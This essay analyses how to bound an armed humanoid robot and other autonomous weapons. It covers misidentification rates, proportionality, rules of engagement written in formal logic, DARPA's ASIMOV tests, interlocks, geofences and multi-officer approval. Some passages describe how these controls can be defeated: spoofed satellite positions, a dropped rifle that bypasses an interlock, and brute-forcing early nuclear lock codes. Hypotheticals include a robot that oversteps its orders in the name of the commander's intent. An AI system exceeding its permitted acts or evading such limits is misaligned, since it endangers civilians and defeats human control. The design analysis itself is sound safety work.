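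An operator can recover some of the missed objects by loosening the setting in bad weather, an approach *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines for cars, but this also produces more false alarms. In a car, a false alarm can cause needless braking that annoys the passengers. But if loosening the robot's setting at the junction raised the share of non-targets wrongly flagged from 1% to 3%, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

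Researchers also have few realistic images to test on. Foggy Driving, a test set for cars, has only 101 real images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reviews video collections for spotting drones from the ground and finds that several show only clear weather, even at night. HazyDet, a collection for drones looking down through haze, is far larger, with 383,000 labelled objects, but many of its images are synthetic. The detector its creators built for haze beat the closest competitor by only 1.5 percentage points on real hazy images.

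A detector can do worse in an unfamiliar place even in good weather. Infrared cameras work at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in surroundings, altitude, weather and viewpoint between collections of infrared drone images, which make it hard for a detector that works well on one collection to do so on another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used models that relate images to words to sort a classifier's mistakes into groups that people can understand. On military images, the groups followed the surroundings, although their descriptions overlapped. That would fit a classifier that relies partly on the background, which could make a tank harder to recognise in a car park than in a field.

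*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which may be the most relevant test, tried publicly available detectors on a new set of military images with small and half-hidden objects. But it merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class, so a detector could score perfectly and still treat a bus as a target. The only class for people was "person", so the study can't show whether any of the detectors would tell a fighter from a bystander.

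An inflatable tank with a heater inside can match the outline and warmth in a target profile, while the crew of a real tank hides both. Average precision on ordinary vehicles doesn't measure how often this deception would work. The ICRC expects commanders to understand how a weapon will react to such deception before they use it, which may be difficult if the weapon relies on a neural network.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

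An attack on a lawful target can still hurt civilians. The rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but the two have no common unit and both depend on the circumstances at the time.

On the morning of a large air raid, destroying the radar beside the block of flats might save several aircraft and their crews. A week later, with the rest of the air-defence network in ruins, destroying it might achieve almost nothing. The expected harm to the residents could be identical on both days, and the Harpy's signal library would give the same match, yet the attack might be lawful only on the first day.

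Sensors can't measure all the civilian harm an attack may cause. A robot's cameras can't count people behind a wall. The ICRC also includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the consequences of damaging infrastructure that civilians depend on, and a robot can't observe that harm because it happens later.

Sari adds that nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before the target is chosen, and an autonomous weapon chooses its target after launch. An army then has three options. It can send the case back to a person, which takes time and a working radio. It can let the machine weigh the harm, though there is wide agreement that current AI can't do this well. Or it can program the machine to break off whenever civilians or civilian property might suffer, which avoids having to weigh the harm but makes the weapon much less useful.

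Some approaches would have people do part of the calculation in advance. The simplest is a cap on expected civilian deaths, which is easy to program. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts a casualty value from military doctrine to measure how much civilian harm language models tolerate in simulated conflicts. Such a number works as a measure of harm, but it leaves out the military advantage that the harm must be weighed against. A cap of five deaths would permit an attack expected to kill five civilians and a single sentry, but forbid one expected to kill six civilians and destroy the headquarters directing the whole offensive.

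A commander could instead set a separate cap for each type of target and let it expire after, say, an hour. This would be better because a person would have considered the military advantage recently. It would still fail if the headquarters moved out after ten minutes. The robot would also need a sound estimate of how many civilians were present to apply any cap above zero.

Another approach uses location. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI assistant predicts a vehicle's path and picks out a stretch where, under rules set beforehand, an attack would harm no civilians or protected infrastructure. This seems the most workable of the proposals, because allowing no civilian harm avoids having to weigh lives against military gain. It depends on the area actually being empty of civilians and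 protected infrastructure, and it would rule out many attacks that the law allows.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023) reports broad agreement among states that existing law lets machines support these judgements. Participants in its workshop also held that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Proportionality seems to be one of those rules. Software can estimate a blast radius or warn that a bus is approaching, but a person should weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, unless the robot is allowed to attack only when it expects no civilian harm.

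### People misidentify targets too

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

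Ramos concludes that a machine should not make such decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. A child crouching by a city street could be playing, hurt or burying a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, while software only compares patterns.

Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for this, because human judgement failed in it. He concedes that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But a robot making the decision would probably have fired too, since by his account every input supported the same conclusion. An independent source, such as a reliable map of where his own men were, might have helped, and would be worth having whether a person or a machine decides.

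In other cases, people overrode good sensor data. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded the aircraft climbing. In Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators followed a car for hours and still mistook its driver for a bomber.

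The base-rate arithmetic applies to soldiers as well, and a nervous sentry might do worse than the 1% at the junction. It is therefore fair to argue that a robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the soldiers it replaces. Nobody has the figures for that comparison, though. Armies investigate some of their worst mistakes, but they don't count the times a soldier looked at a civilian and correctly held fire, so we can't calculate an equivalent error rate for humans.

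Because an army can replace a robot, the robot could wait for much stronger evidence before firing than a frightened soldier would, even to the point of letting someone else shoot first. This is an advantage only if the army sets the robot up to wait. But a fault in a shared profile affects every robot that uses it, whereas a tired platoon's mistake usually stays with that platoon.

### Objects only, or people as well

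The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, and it wants a treaty ban on using them against people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) also calls for such a ban. This largely matches existing practice, since most such weapons so far attack missiles, radars and similar equipment. Attacks on objects can still harm people, because tanks have crews, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender. But a tank is easier to recognise than a human fighter, and its legal status is far more stable.

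An army could object that the restriction protects its most common target, enemy infantry. A robot that may attack only tanks and radars would have to let infantry pass through the junction on foot or in ordinary trucks. The army could also argue that a commander should be free to permit attacks on people where civilians really have left, because nearly every flag there would be right, as in the last row of the table.

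That argument works for telling fighters from civilians, but not for recognising surrender or wounds. The people left in an emptied area are mostly fighters, any of whom may stop being a lawful target at any moment, and removing the civilians doesn't make a detector any better at recognising an unconscious man. The ICRC warns that using weapons that can't recognise when a fighter has stopped being a lawful target, especially in large numbers, may amount to denying quarter, the war crime of leaving no survivors.

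On current evidence, restricting targets to objects is the better rule for a robot acting without supervision, but it would considerably limit what the robot at the junction could do. A robot with a rifle can do little to a tank, so it would serve as a sentry, reporting people and waiting for the supervisor to select them as targets. If the radio failed, it could not fire at anyone. It could still park the truck across the road, which no target profile covers.

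## Writing rules for everything else the robot may do

A robot that never selects a target can still help to kill people. In May 2026 Foundation released footage of its Phantom robot loading a mortar (The Spokesman-Review, *Armed robots are on the horizon*). If a soldier aims the mortar, the robot selects no target, but each shell it loads may kill someone. The robot at the junction could also seize a farmer's tractor, search a house, trap a man in a doorway or send a drone after him. An army that wants to bound such a robot has to write rules for all its conduct.

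### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

An army can list what the robot must not do and allow everything else, or list what it may do and forbid everything else.

A list of forbidden acts is always incomplete, because whether an act is harmful depends on the object, the place and the moment. Parking a truck is harmless in a depot but may be deadly on the only road to a hospital. If a robot can perform 50 acts on 200 kinds of object in 20 kinds of situation, there are 200,000 combinations to consider, and 40 billion sequences of two. Each new skill adds another 4,000 combinations. A broad entry such as "do not endanger civilians" covers far more combinations, but it requires the robot to judge which acts endanger civilians, and the list was supposed to replace that judgement.

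*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes one way to repair such a list. A language model takes a rule for robots, invents a situation that tests it, and uses the result to amend the rule to make it more general. This can close gaps before a robot encounters them, but nobody can tell whether any remain. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, raises the same problem for rule-based systems in general, which handle unforeseen situations badly because their designers have to choose the rules in advance.

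A permitted list usually fails more safely, because the robot does nothing when the list leaves out an act it needs. But this also makes the robot less useful. Suppose the list covers 90% of the acts that ordinary jobs require, and a typical job takes ten different acts. If the gaps fall at random, the robot can finish only about 35% of its jobs without asking someone. The table gives hypothetical examples of what each kind of list gets wrong.

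| Act | A forbidden-list entry and a gap in it | What the robot couldn't do if the act were missing from its permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a vehicle | "Take no civilian cars" leaves out tractors | Move a stalled car off a railway crossing |
| Picking up a weapon | "Use no machine guns" leaves out grenades | Carry a dropped rifle away from children |
| Entering a house | "Enter no homes" leaves out a tent with a family in it | Pull someone out of a fire |
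| Blocking a road | "Never park across the road" leaves out felling a tree | Stop traffic before a collapsed bridge |
| Detaining someone | "Tie nobody up" leaves out standing in the only doorway | Hold a surrendered fighter until soldiers arrive |
| Ordering another machine to act | "Order no strikes" leaves out marking a house that a drone then attacks | Ask a drone to look behind a hill |

A permitted list doesn't remove the need for detail either. "May drive the truck" still allows the robot to block an ambulance with it, so each entry needs conditions. The sensible compromise is probably a short permitted list for weapons, vehicles, entry, detention and commands to other machines, and a forbidden list for low-risk acts such as walking, looking and carrying boxes. The robot would then be least flexible where a mistake could kill someone, although the army would still lose some of the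 versatility it paid for.

### Turning rules of engagement into logic

Rules of engagement already contain both kinds of list, and they cover more than the law does. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the American military's law of war manual, which describes them as reflecting legal, policy and operational considerations. A commander might forbid a lawful search because it would anger a village whose help the army needs, then allow it a week later.

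To formalise a rule, its author first has to decide what kind of rule it is. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, offers three labels. If $p$ stands for an act, then:

- Obligation, $O\,p$, means that the robot must do $p$.
- Prohibition, $F\,p$, means that the robot must not do $p$. It equals $O\,\neg p$, an obligation to refrain, since $\neg$ means "not".
- Permission, $P\,p$, means that the robot has no obligation to refrain from $p$, or $\neg O\,\neg p$.

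Under this definition, the robot may do anything no rule forbids, as with a forbidden list. A permitted list requires a stronger kind of permission, which someone must expressly grant.

Confusing a permission with an obligation can get people killed. "Sentries may fire on a vehicle that ignores two warnings" is a permission, so a sentry who sees children in the back seat can hold fire. If a programmer writes it as "if the vehicle ignores two warnings, fire", it becomes an obligation, and the robot must fire even if it detects the children.

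Whoever writes the rules must then replace words such as "positively identified" with something a computer can test. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, give an invented example in which an autonomous weapon faces approaching armoured vehicles. Their rules of engagement include 85% precision for targets (the share of flagged targets that are real) and 75% recall, so the weapon misses a quarter of the real targets. For non-targets, the figures are 95% precision and 92% recall. The classifier's overall accuracy must be at least 88%.

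These numbers are easy to check, but the accuracy figure comes from tests before the mission, so it can't confirm that the classifier has identified a particular vehicle correctly. The precision could also fall sharply on a road with many more civilians, as the junction arithmetic showed.

### Two rules for the junction

Temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen, adds time to these rules. Suppose the robot has parked the truck across the road on the unit's orders, and the unit now gives it two obligations. The closure rule is "while a closure order is in force, keep the road blocked." The ambulance rule is "when an ambulance is waiting, open the road within 60 seconds."

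Let $c$ mean that a closure order is in force, $b$ that the truck is blocking the road, and $a$ that an ambulance is waiting to pass. The closure rule becomes

$$\Box\,(c \rightarrow b).$$

The box $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on", and the arrow $\rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The ambulance rule becomes

$$\Box\,(a \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,60]}\,\neg b).$$

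The diamond $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and the numbers below it limit that to the next 60 seconds. Without the numbers, the robot could comply by moving the truck next week.

The rules conflict when an ambulance arrives during a closure. If the order stays in force for the next minute, the closure rule requires the truck to stay in place for that whole minute and the ambulance rule requires it to move, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

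A simple consistency check wouldn't find this problem, because it only tests whether at least one course of events satisfies both rules, and a night without ambulances does. Engineers have to apply a much stricter test of whether the robot can comply no matter what the supervisor and the traffic do.

Ranking the ambulance rule higher amounts to writing an exception into the closure rule:

$$\Box\,((c \land \neg a) \rightarrow b).$$

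The new symbol $\land$ means "and", so the rule requires the robot to block the road only when a closure order is in force and no ambulance is waiting. The robot can now obey both rules for as long as the ambulance waits. But once the ambulance starts moving, it is no longer waiting, so $a$ becomes false and the rule requires the truck to block the road again while the ambulance is still in the gap. The rule's author has to redefine $a$ so that it stays true until the ambulance is clear, and allow the truck time to return.

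The enemy could also exploit the exception, since painting a red cross on a van might be enough to get it through. Ranking the closure rule higher would prevent this, but a patient could die in the queue. The better ranking depends on whether the closure is meant to stop a few smugglers or a column of tanks, but a fixed ranking must be chosen before anyone knows which.

The unit might want the robot always to be able to reopen the road, even if it never does. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that the common linear form of temporal logic can't express that something always remains possible. Expressing this requires a branching form, which describes many possible futures instead of one.

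### Rankings and weights

Rankings can also be fragile in software. Nallur describes an experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield, who gave a humanoid robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws: don't harm people, obey orders, and protect yourself, in that order. Every few seconds, a program predicted the results of the robot's planned action and penalized breaking the first law most heavily. Nallur warns that a small change to the code, even a typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

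In another method that Nallur covers, the machine picks a plan that breaks no rules or, if there isn't one, a plan that breaks as few as possible. Simply counting broken rules would work poorly at the junction, because the machine would choose a plan that involved one killing over a plan that involved two parking offences.

Weights allow finer trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose them. Akay and colleagues compare two invented scenarios on force protection, a stand-in for the military advantage of engaging, and on proportionality, where a higher score means force is more likely to be permissible. The first scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. With weights of 54% and 46%, the first scenario scores higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. A method that takes account of an expert's expectations gives weights of 7% and 93%, and with the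 same sensor data and averages, the second scenario scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

Their weights depend partly on how much a measure varies across simulations. They say that if casualties stayed high in every scenario, casualties should count for less. That makes some sense for choosing among the scenarios, since casualties wouldn't help tell them apart, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether any of them was acceptable.

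### What happened with the Rules of the Air

Attempts to formalise the British Rules of the Air for unmanned aircraft have covered very little of the text. Aviation should be an easier case than war, because pilots already follow written rules and most want to avoid collisions.

The document is about 15,000 words long. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Webster's team formalised only three of its rules: aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right if there is a danger of collision, aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The team wrote the rules in temporal logic and tested a simplified model of a drone's control system against them using a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a mathematical model for violations.

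Some passages of the Rules are ambiguous, and Sogokon and colleagues judge it impractical to formalise the whole document. For the three rules, for example, somebody has to decide how close two aircraft must be before there is a "danger of collision", and how far the "vicinity" of an aerodrome extends. Other aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and there is currently no good way to formalise those.

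Road traffic rules raise the same difficulty. A German rule says that a driver moving out to overtake must not endanger anyone following, so researchers had to define "endangered" precisely before they could formalise the rule. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, turned the duty of "reasonable care" into explicit rules on matters such as safe distance. Critics objected that those rules aim to keep the car from being at fault in an accident, when they should aim to avoid the accident.

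A successful check therefore depends on two things outside the mathematics: the formula must match the rule's intended meaning, and the model must match the real machine. Both would be harder to ensure for the junction robot than for a drone, because "hostile intent" is vaguer than "vicinity" and the robot can do far more than a drone can.

### When no action complies

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that there are logical limits to how well any machine can follow moral rules. They set out four dilemmas. Only one leaves the machine with no right action, although people sometimes take that to be the point of the whole argument. In that dilemma, a runaway trolley will hit children unless someone diverts it towards workers. In two others there is a right action, but nobody could recognise it,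 because it depends on a change of heart or on a fact that nobody knows.

The remaining dilemma carries the main result. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a set of railway points, and a robot must decide whether to release her. If the software would ever send a train into a group of workers, she must stay in custody. Otherwise she must go free. The robot has all of the code, and one of the choices is plainly right. Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the right choice for every possible piece of software. The proof goes as follows:

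1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops.
2. Build a new program that takes a program as its input and asks the checker whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the answer is yes, the new program runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Give the new program its own code. If it stops, it must run forever, and if it runs forever, it must stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't exist.
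4. Now write railway software that runs some other program for a limited number of steps, with the limit set by the length of the input, and misdirects a train only if that program stops. A robot that could recognise all dangerous railway software could then do the checker's job, which is impossible.

The mathematics is sound, but its practical consequences are limited. It shows that no method can be right about *every* program, and the paper acknowledges that the troublesome cases may be rare or artificial. A robot could also refuse to install any software that it can't verify. The paper recommends something similar for autonomous weapons software, whose makers would have to supply a proof that a computer can check. The argument also doesn't show that a soldier would do better, because it doesn't cover human judgement.

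The ordinary conflict between the closure rule and the ambulance rule is a more pressing problem. It comes from obligations and has little to do with computability. If a robot had only prohibitions, and none of them forbade standing still, it could nearly always comply by stopping (a truck at speed is an exception). A robot that is obliged to act can't comply that way. Engineers can search a model of the junction for situations where the robot can't obey every rule and decide beforehand what it should do in each, but they will find only the situations that their model contains.

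### Commander's intent

Commanders can't foresee everything when they write orders, so they also state their intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the result they want. A sergeant who understands the purpose can depart from the plan when it stops making sense.

Suppose the robot's order is "let no vehicle through before dawn", and its purpose is to keep enemy reinforcements away from a bridge. The robot could follow the order literally and still let 50 fighters walk past, turn back its own side's retreating trucks, or wreck the road that the army needs the next morning. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that a machine may technically follow its orders while doing something people would find unacceptable.

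Telling the robot to follow the commander's intent creates the opposite risk. A robot that understands its job as "protect the bridge" may decide that seizing a bus or searching nearby houses would help. It is safer to let the intent rule out acts that the list permits, but never add new ones. When the robot sees that its order no longer serves the purpose, it can stop and ask. It would show less initiative than a good sergeant, and it could not ask anyone while the radio was down.

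### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme that tries to measure this sort of compliance. ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) develops tests of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It does not build weapons or their software. The programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the work but does not explain how to measure it.

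In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. It suggested measuring rules of engagement, no-strike lists, keep-out zones, nearby people and property, and the ability to disengage. A benchmark had to be able to score 80% of the test situations by the end of the first phase and 95% by the end of the second. Its repeatability had to rise from 68% to 95%. In DARPA's worked example, if 30 out of 50 slightly varied situations return the same score, repeatability is 60%. A benchmark could therefore reach 95% repeatability by returning the same wrong score nearly every time.

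DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December, including Lockheed Martin, the software firms Kitware and CoVar, and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." As of early December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published overall results.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative published test. It is very probably a product of ASIMOV, since DARPA funded it, Kitware helped develop it, and Duality AI, which supplied the simulator, announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

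REBAR breaks the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulation can record. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier settings. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

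A buyer who looks only at a drone's score could prefer the worse of two runs, because the score is the difficulty, from 0 to 100, of the easiest item the drone passed. In the paper's example, a drone that passes items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 67%.

Diller and colleagues say that breaking principles down in this way takes a lot of expert labour, and that simulation can't measure some things, such as whether a physical off switch works. They report scores for five abilities, all concerning recognising objects, marking targets and completing the mission, so the scores would not show whether a robot might take a truck or enter a house.

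## Limits set by hardware, area and time

A rule about ambulances works only if the robot recognises an ambulance. An army can also set limits that depend on simpler facts, such as whether a switch is closed, how many rounds are left, where the robot is and what time it is.

### What each limit reads and blocks

The failures in this table are inferred from how the devices work. There don't seem to be published figures for how often these failures happen on armed robots.

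| Limit | What it reads | What it blocks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing interlock | Switches or coded messages | Power to the firing mechanism | Someone bypasses it with altered parts, or it stays locked when the post needs defending |
| Authorised-controller check | The code or signature on each command | Commands from anyone else | The enemy captures a console, or jams the genuine one |
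| Ammunition limit | Nothing, because the magazine just runs out | Every shot after the last round | The robot reloads, or runs out during an attack |
| Geofence | The robot's position | Movement or fire across a line | A false signal shifts the position |
| Expiry time | A clock | Use of a permission after a set time | The clock is wrong, or the permission lapses in mid-fight |
| Self-deactivation | A timer, battery level or tamper sensor | Any further use of the weapon | It never triggers and leaves a live weapon behind, or a hard knock triggers it early |

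The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a firing interlock that works roughly as follows:

1. The firing circuit stays cut off from the machine's power for as long as possible, so that a short circuit can't set off the weapon.
2. The controller sends an "arm" message that carries the identifier of that particular weapon.
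3. The controller takes a separate action, which sends a different "fire" message.
4. The weapon fires only if both messages are valid and arrive in the right order.

The guide bars AI from controlling these circuits. But the controller can be a person or software, so the interlock doesn't guarantee that a human has decided anything.

The guide also states that "both messages should not originate within" the machine that fires. This could mean that neither message may come from the robot, in which case the robot at the junction can't fire once the radio drops. It could also mean that only one has to come from outside. The unit could then arm the rifle at the start of the shift and leave the "fire" message to the robot's software, so the interlock would block very little for the rest of the night.

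A gun turret can have a hard stop, a solid block that keeps the barrel from swinging towards the unit's own trucks, or a soft stop, which does the same in software. In one of the guide's examples, a machine used the wrong no-fire area and shot into its own structure. A humanoid has no turret to block, so its rifle can point wherever its arms allow.

The Department of Defense recommends that a machine obey one authorised controller at a time. It should refuse any command that its current mode doesn't allow, report the refusal and take a preset action, such as doing nothing. This would prevent an enemy with an ordinary radio from giving orders, but an authorised supervisor could still give a bad one.

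For self-deactivation, the guide recommends warning the operator before a weapon destroys itself, and neutralising the weapon without leaving unexploded munitions. A robot on a public road should probably disable its firing circuit permanently rather than explode.

### When the position is wrong

Suppose the unit draws a geofence two kilometres square around the junction, and an enemy transmitter imitates the satellite navigation signal. If the false signal shifts the robot's calculated position 500 metres to the east, the robot will stop 500 metres short of the eastern edge and can walk 500 metres past the western edge without detecting a breach.

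Engineers can compare the satellite position with an estimate based on the robot's own steps and turns. This would catch a sudden jump, but a slow shift is harder to detect. If the robot's own estimate drifts by 2% of the distance walked, it could be off by 100 metres after five kilometres, and a false satellite signal could shift the reported position by about that much without being detected. Designers must also decide what the robot does when it has no position at all. Jamming would disable a robot that stops, but it would let one that carries on leave its permitted area.

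A boundary on a robot's movement doesn't limit where its bullets go. To keep fire inside the boundary, the software also needs the direction of the barrel and the distance to whatever lies behind the target. An error of one degree in direction moves the point of impact by about five metres at 300 metres and about 35 metres at two kilometres, which is within a rifle bullet's range. Vehicles also need room to brake, and a barrier function (a type of safety filter) can slow them before they reach the boundary.

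### How far the robot can get in 12 hours

Without a fence, the area a robot could reach depends on its speed $v$ and the time $t$ since anyone last controlled it:

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

A robot that walks at 5 km/h for the 12-hour shift can get 60 kilometres away, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If it takes the truck and drives at 50 km/h, it can get 600 kilometres away, and the area grows to about 1.13 million square kilometres, roughly twice the size of mainland France. Moving ten times faster makes the area a hundred times larger because area grows with the square of the distance.

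These are upper limits, because they assume open ground in every direction and enough power, which a walking robot may well lack. The area a robot can reach within a time limit depends heavily on which equipment it can use. A driving robot can reach the walker's 11,300 square kilometres in 72 minutes, so a commander who approved a 12-hour permission for a robot on foot would have to cut it to 72 minutes to keep the same bound once the robot had a truck.

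The geofence around the junction encloses four square kilometres however fast the robot moves. An expiry time is also useful, because it still limits how far the robot can travel if a false satellite signal defeats the geofence. The robot's clock should not take its time from the same satellites, because one transmitter could then defeat both limits.

A weapon's reach also matters legally, because a commander might be able to vouch for every possible strike, as the ICRC demands, in a cleared area of four square kilometres but not in an area twice the size of France. This is one reason treaty proposals often limit both area and duration.

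### The rifle in the ditch

Suppose the unit has fitted a good interlock to the robot's rifle, and a wounded fighter drops his own rifle in a ditch by the junction. If the robot picks up the fighter's rifle, the interlock won't stop it from firing that rifle, and it doesn't restrict how the robot uses the truck.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) work for a security company and their paper, *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, hasn't been peer reviewed, but it offers a simple and useful way to think about this gap: a control can be bypassed unless every possible route to the outcome passes through it. The robot at the junction might be able to kill someone with its own rifle, the rifle in the ditch, a grenade, the truck or a drone it commands. The interlock covers only one of those five routes. A single interlock can cover a ship's gun because there is only one route to control.

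An army could respond by taking away the truck's keys and fitting its own rifles with locks that open only for authorised users. These measures don't rely on the robot's software, but they don't cover the enemy's rifle or a farmer's tractor. A locked rifle may also fail to fire for a soldier who grabs it during an attack.

Restricting a robot's hands can prevent it from using weapons that nobody foresaw. A hand with thick, mitten-like fingers can lift crates but can't fit a finger inside a trigger guard. But it also can't use a power drill, and it may still be able to turn a steering wheel or drop a shell into a mortar.

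A third remedy is to require a signed permission for each class of equipment. *ARC* (2026) describes a scheme that permits one identified robot to do one class of task at one site, so a robot cleared for warehouse work needs a separate permission to work in a care home. An army could issue similar permissions, such as "drive this truck at this junction". *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) reports a small trial, with language-model planners and no physical robot, in which a checker using signed permissions refused every unauthorised action the planners produced.

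A truck could check for such a permission electronically before it starts. The rifle in the ditch can't, so the robot's own hand controller would have to stop the hand from gripping it, which requires something to recognise the object as a rifle. The controller could block the hand from gripping anything it doesn't recognise, but the robot would then be of little use for clearing rubble.

The best limit depends on the robot's job. A robot that only carries supplies can have blunt hands, and the unit can keep the truck keys. A sentry could also have blunt hands, with its rifle bolted to a mount so that the sentry could fire only through the mount's interlock. For a control program such as Fury, which has no hands, signed permissions seem best because every drone and vehicle it commands can check a signature.

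### Keys that the weapon makes for itself

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed an activation scheme based on what he called codified keys. Nobody holds these keys. The weapon generates a new one each time it senses a target, in three stages:

1. Its sensors record the target's position, behaviour, markings, possessions and so on.
2. Software combines these readings with the weapon's identity, a time stamp and a label such as "hostile" or "neutral". The result is the key.
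3. The key triggers one of 14 switching rules. Some allow an attack or invite a person to carry it out. Others forbid it, track someone who has surrendered without attacking, disarm the weapon, destroy it if the enemy captures it, or stop it when a ceasefire begins.

If a key triggers more than one rule, the weapon treats this as a conflict, waits for another key and cancels any action that hasn't started. Holding fire is a sensible response to a conflict. The ceasefire rule is also useful, because it depends mainly on a clock.

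But the scheme gives much less protection than the word "key" suggests. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it writes "hostile" into the key, and the key can then permit the attack. An interlock is valuable because it checks something other than the model's output, and most of these rules don't. One rule also destroys the weapon whenever it can no longer move, which would be a poor choice for a humanoid because a fall could trigger it.

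### Several officers at once

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, set out in November, relies on outside approval. An army would register each robot under a responsible legal person and turn the mission plan into rules that a computer can test. A separate checking program would then allow each proposed act, deny it or refer it to someone else. For selected types of attack, several officers' approvals must coincide:

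1. The plan names the officers, such as a commander and a legal officer, and sets how many approvals an attack needs. The minimum is two.
2. The system divides the credential for the attack into shares, and each officer's checking program holds one.
3. The robot proposes an attack.
4. Each program releases its share only if it reaches its own "allow" verdict.
5. The attack can go ahead once enough shares have been combined.

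Programs issue the verdicts by applying written rules. Unless those rules refer the case to the officers, a target could receive both approvals without either officer looking at it.

The approvals also have to be independent. Wu and colleagues would count two approvals as one if the same administrator controls both, since that person could produce them alone. Blycha and colleagues require separate administration, but two officers who look at the same blurred image may still make the same mistake.

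Joint approval also takes time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that organisations should consider the risk of requiring joint approval where safety requires an immediate response. Suppose each officer is reachable 90% of the time and would wrongly approve 10% of unlawful attacks, and that these probabilities are all independent. Requiring approval from two named officers cuts wrongful approvals to 1%, but both officers are reachable only 81% of the time. Accepting approval from any two of three officers raises availability to about 97%, but raises wrongful approvals to nearly 3%.

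If the robot loses its link, none of the officers can approve anything. Blycha and colleagues propose loading some rules on to a chip inside the robot before the mission. The chip would enforce limits on area, time and types of target, and the robot's authority would lapse when it reached a limit. A recall order would take effect only when the link returned, so the limits would have to be tight enough to constrain the robot until then.

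Both schemes are designs, and Musandu supplies no code or test results. Blycha and colleagues describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims. They are running simulations of AI agents with and without the architecture, but have not reported results. They have not yet written a threat model (an account of the attacks the system must withstand). They illustrate the chip with a fictional rescue drone in the mountains and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

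Nobody appears to have published a test of either scheme on a weapon. The closest evidence that Blycha and colleagues cite comes from Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around language models that give advice in the public sector. The layer improved all four models they tested, across about 12,600 scored answers. This result supports keeping the rules outside the model, but the researchers limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded systems that act with high autonomy.

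### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The locks on American nuclear weapons, unlike those two schemes, have been in service for decades. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes permissive action links, devices that require a code before the weapon's arming circuits will work. Other measures disable critical parts on command or when sensors detect tampering. Crews can also remove essential components and store them elsewhere until a valid order arrives.

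Early electronic versions used four digits, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Someone trying one combination a second could get through all 10,000 in under three hours. Later versions locked after a few attempts, and some used six digits.

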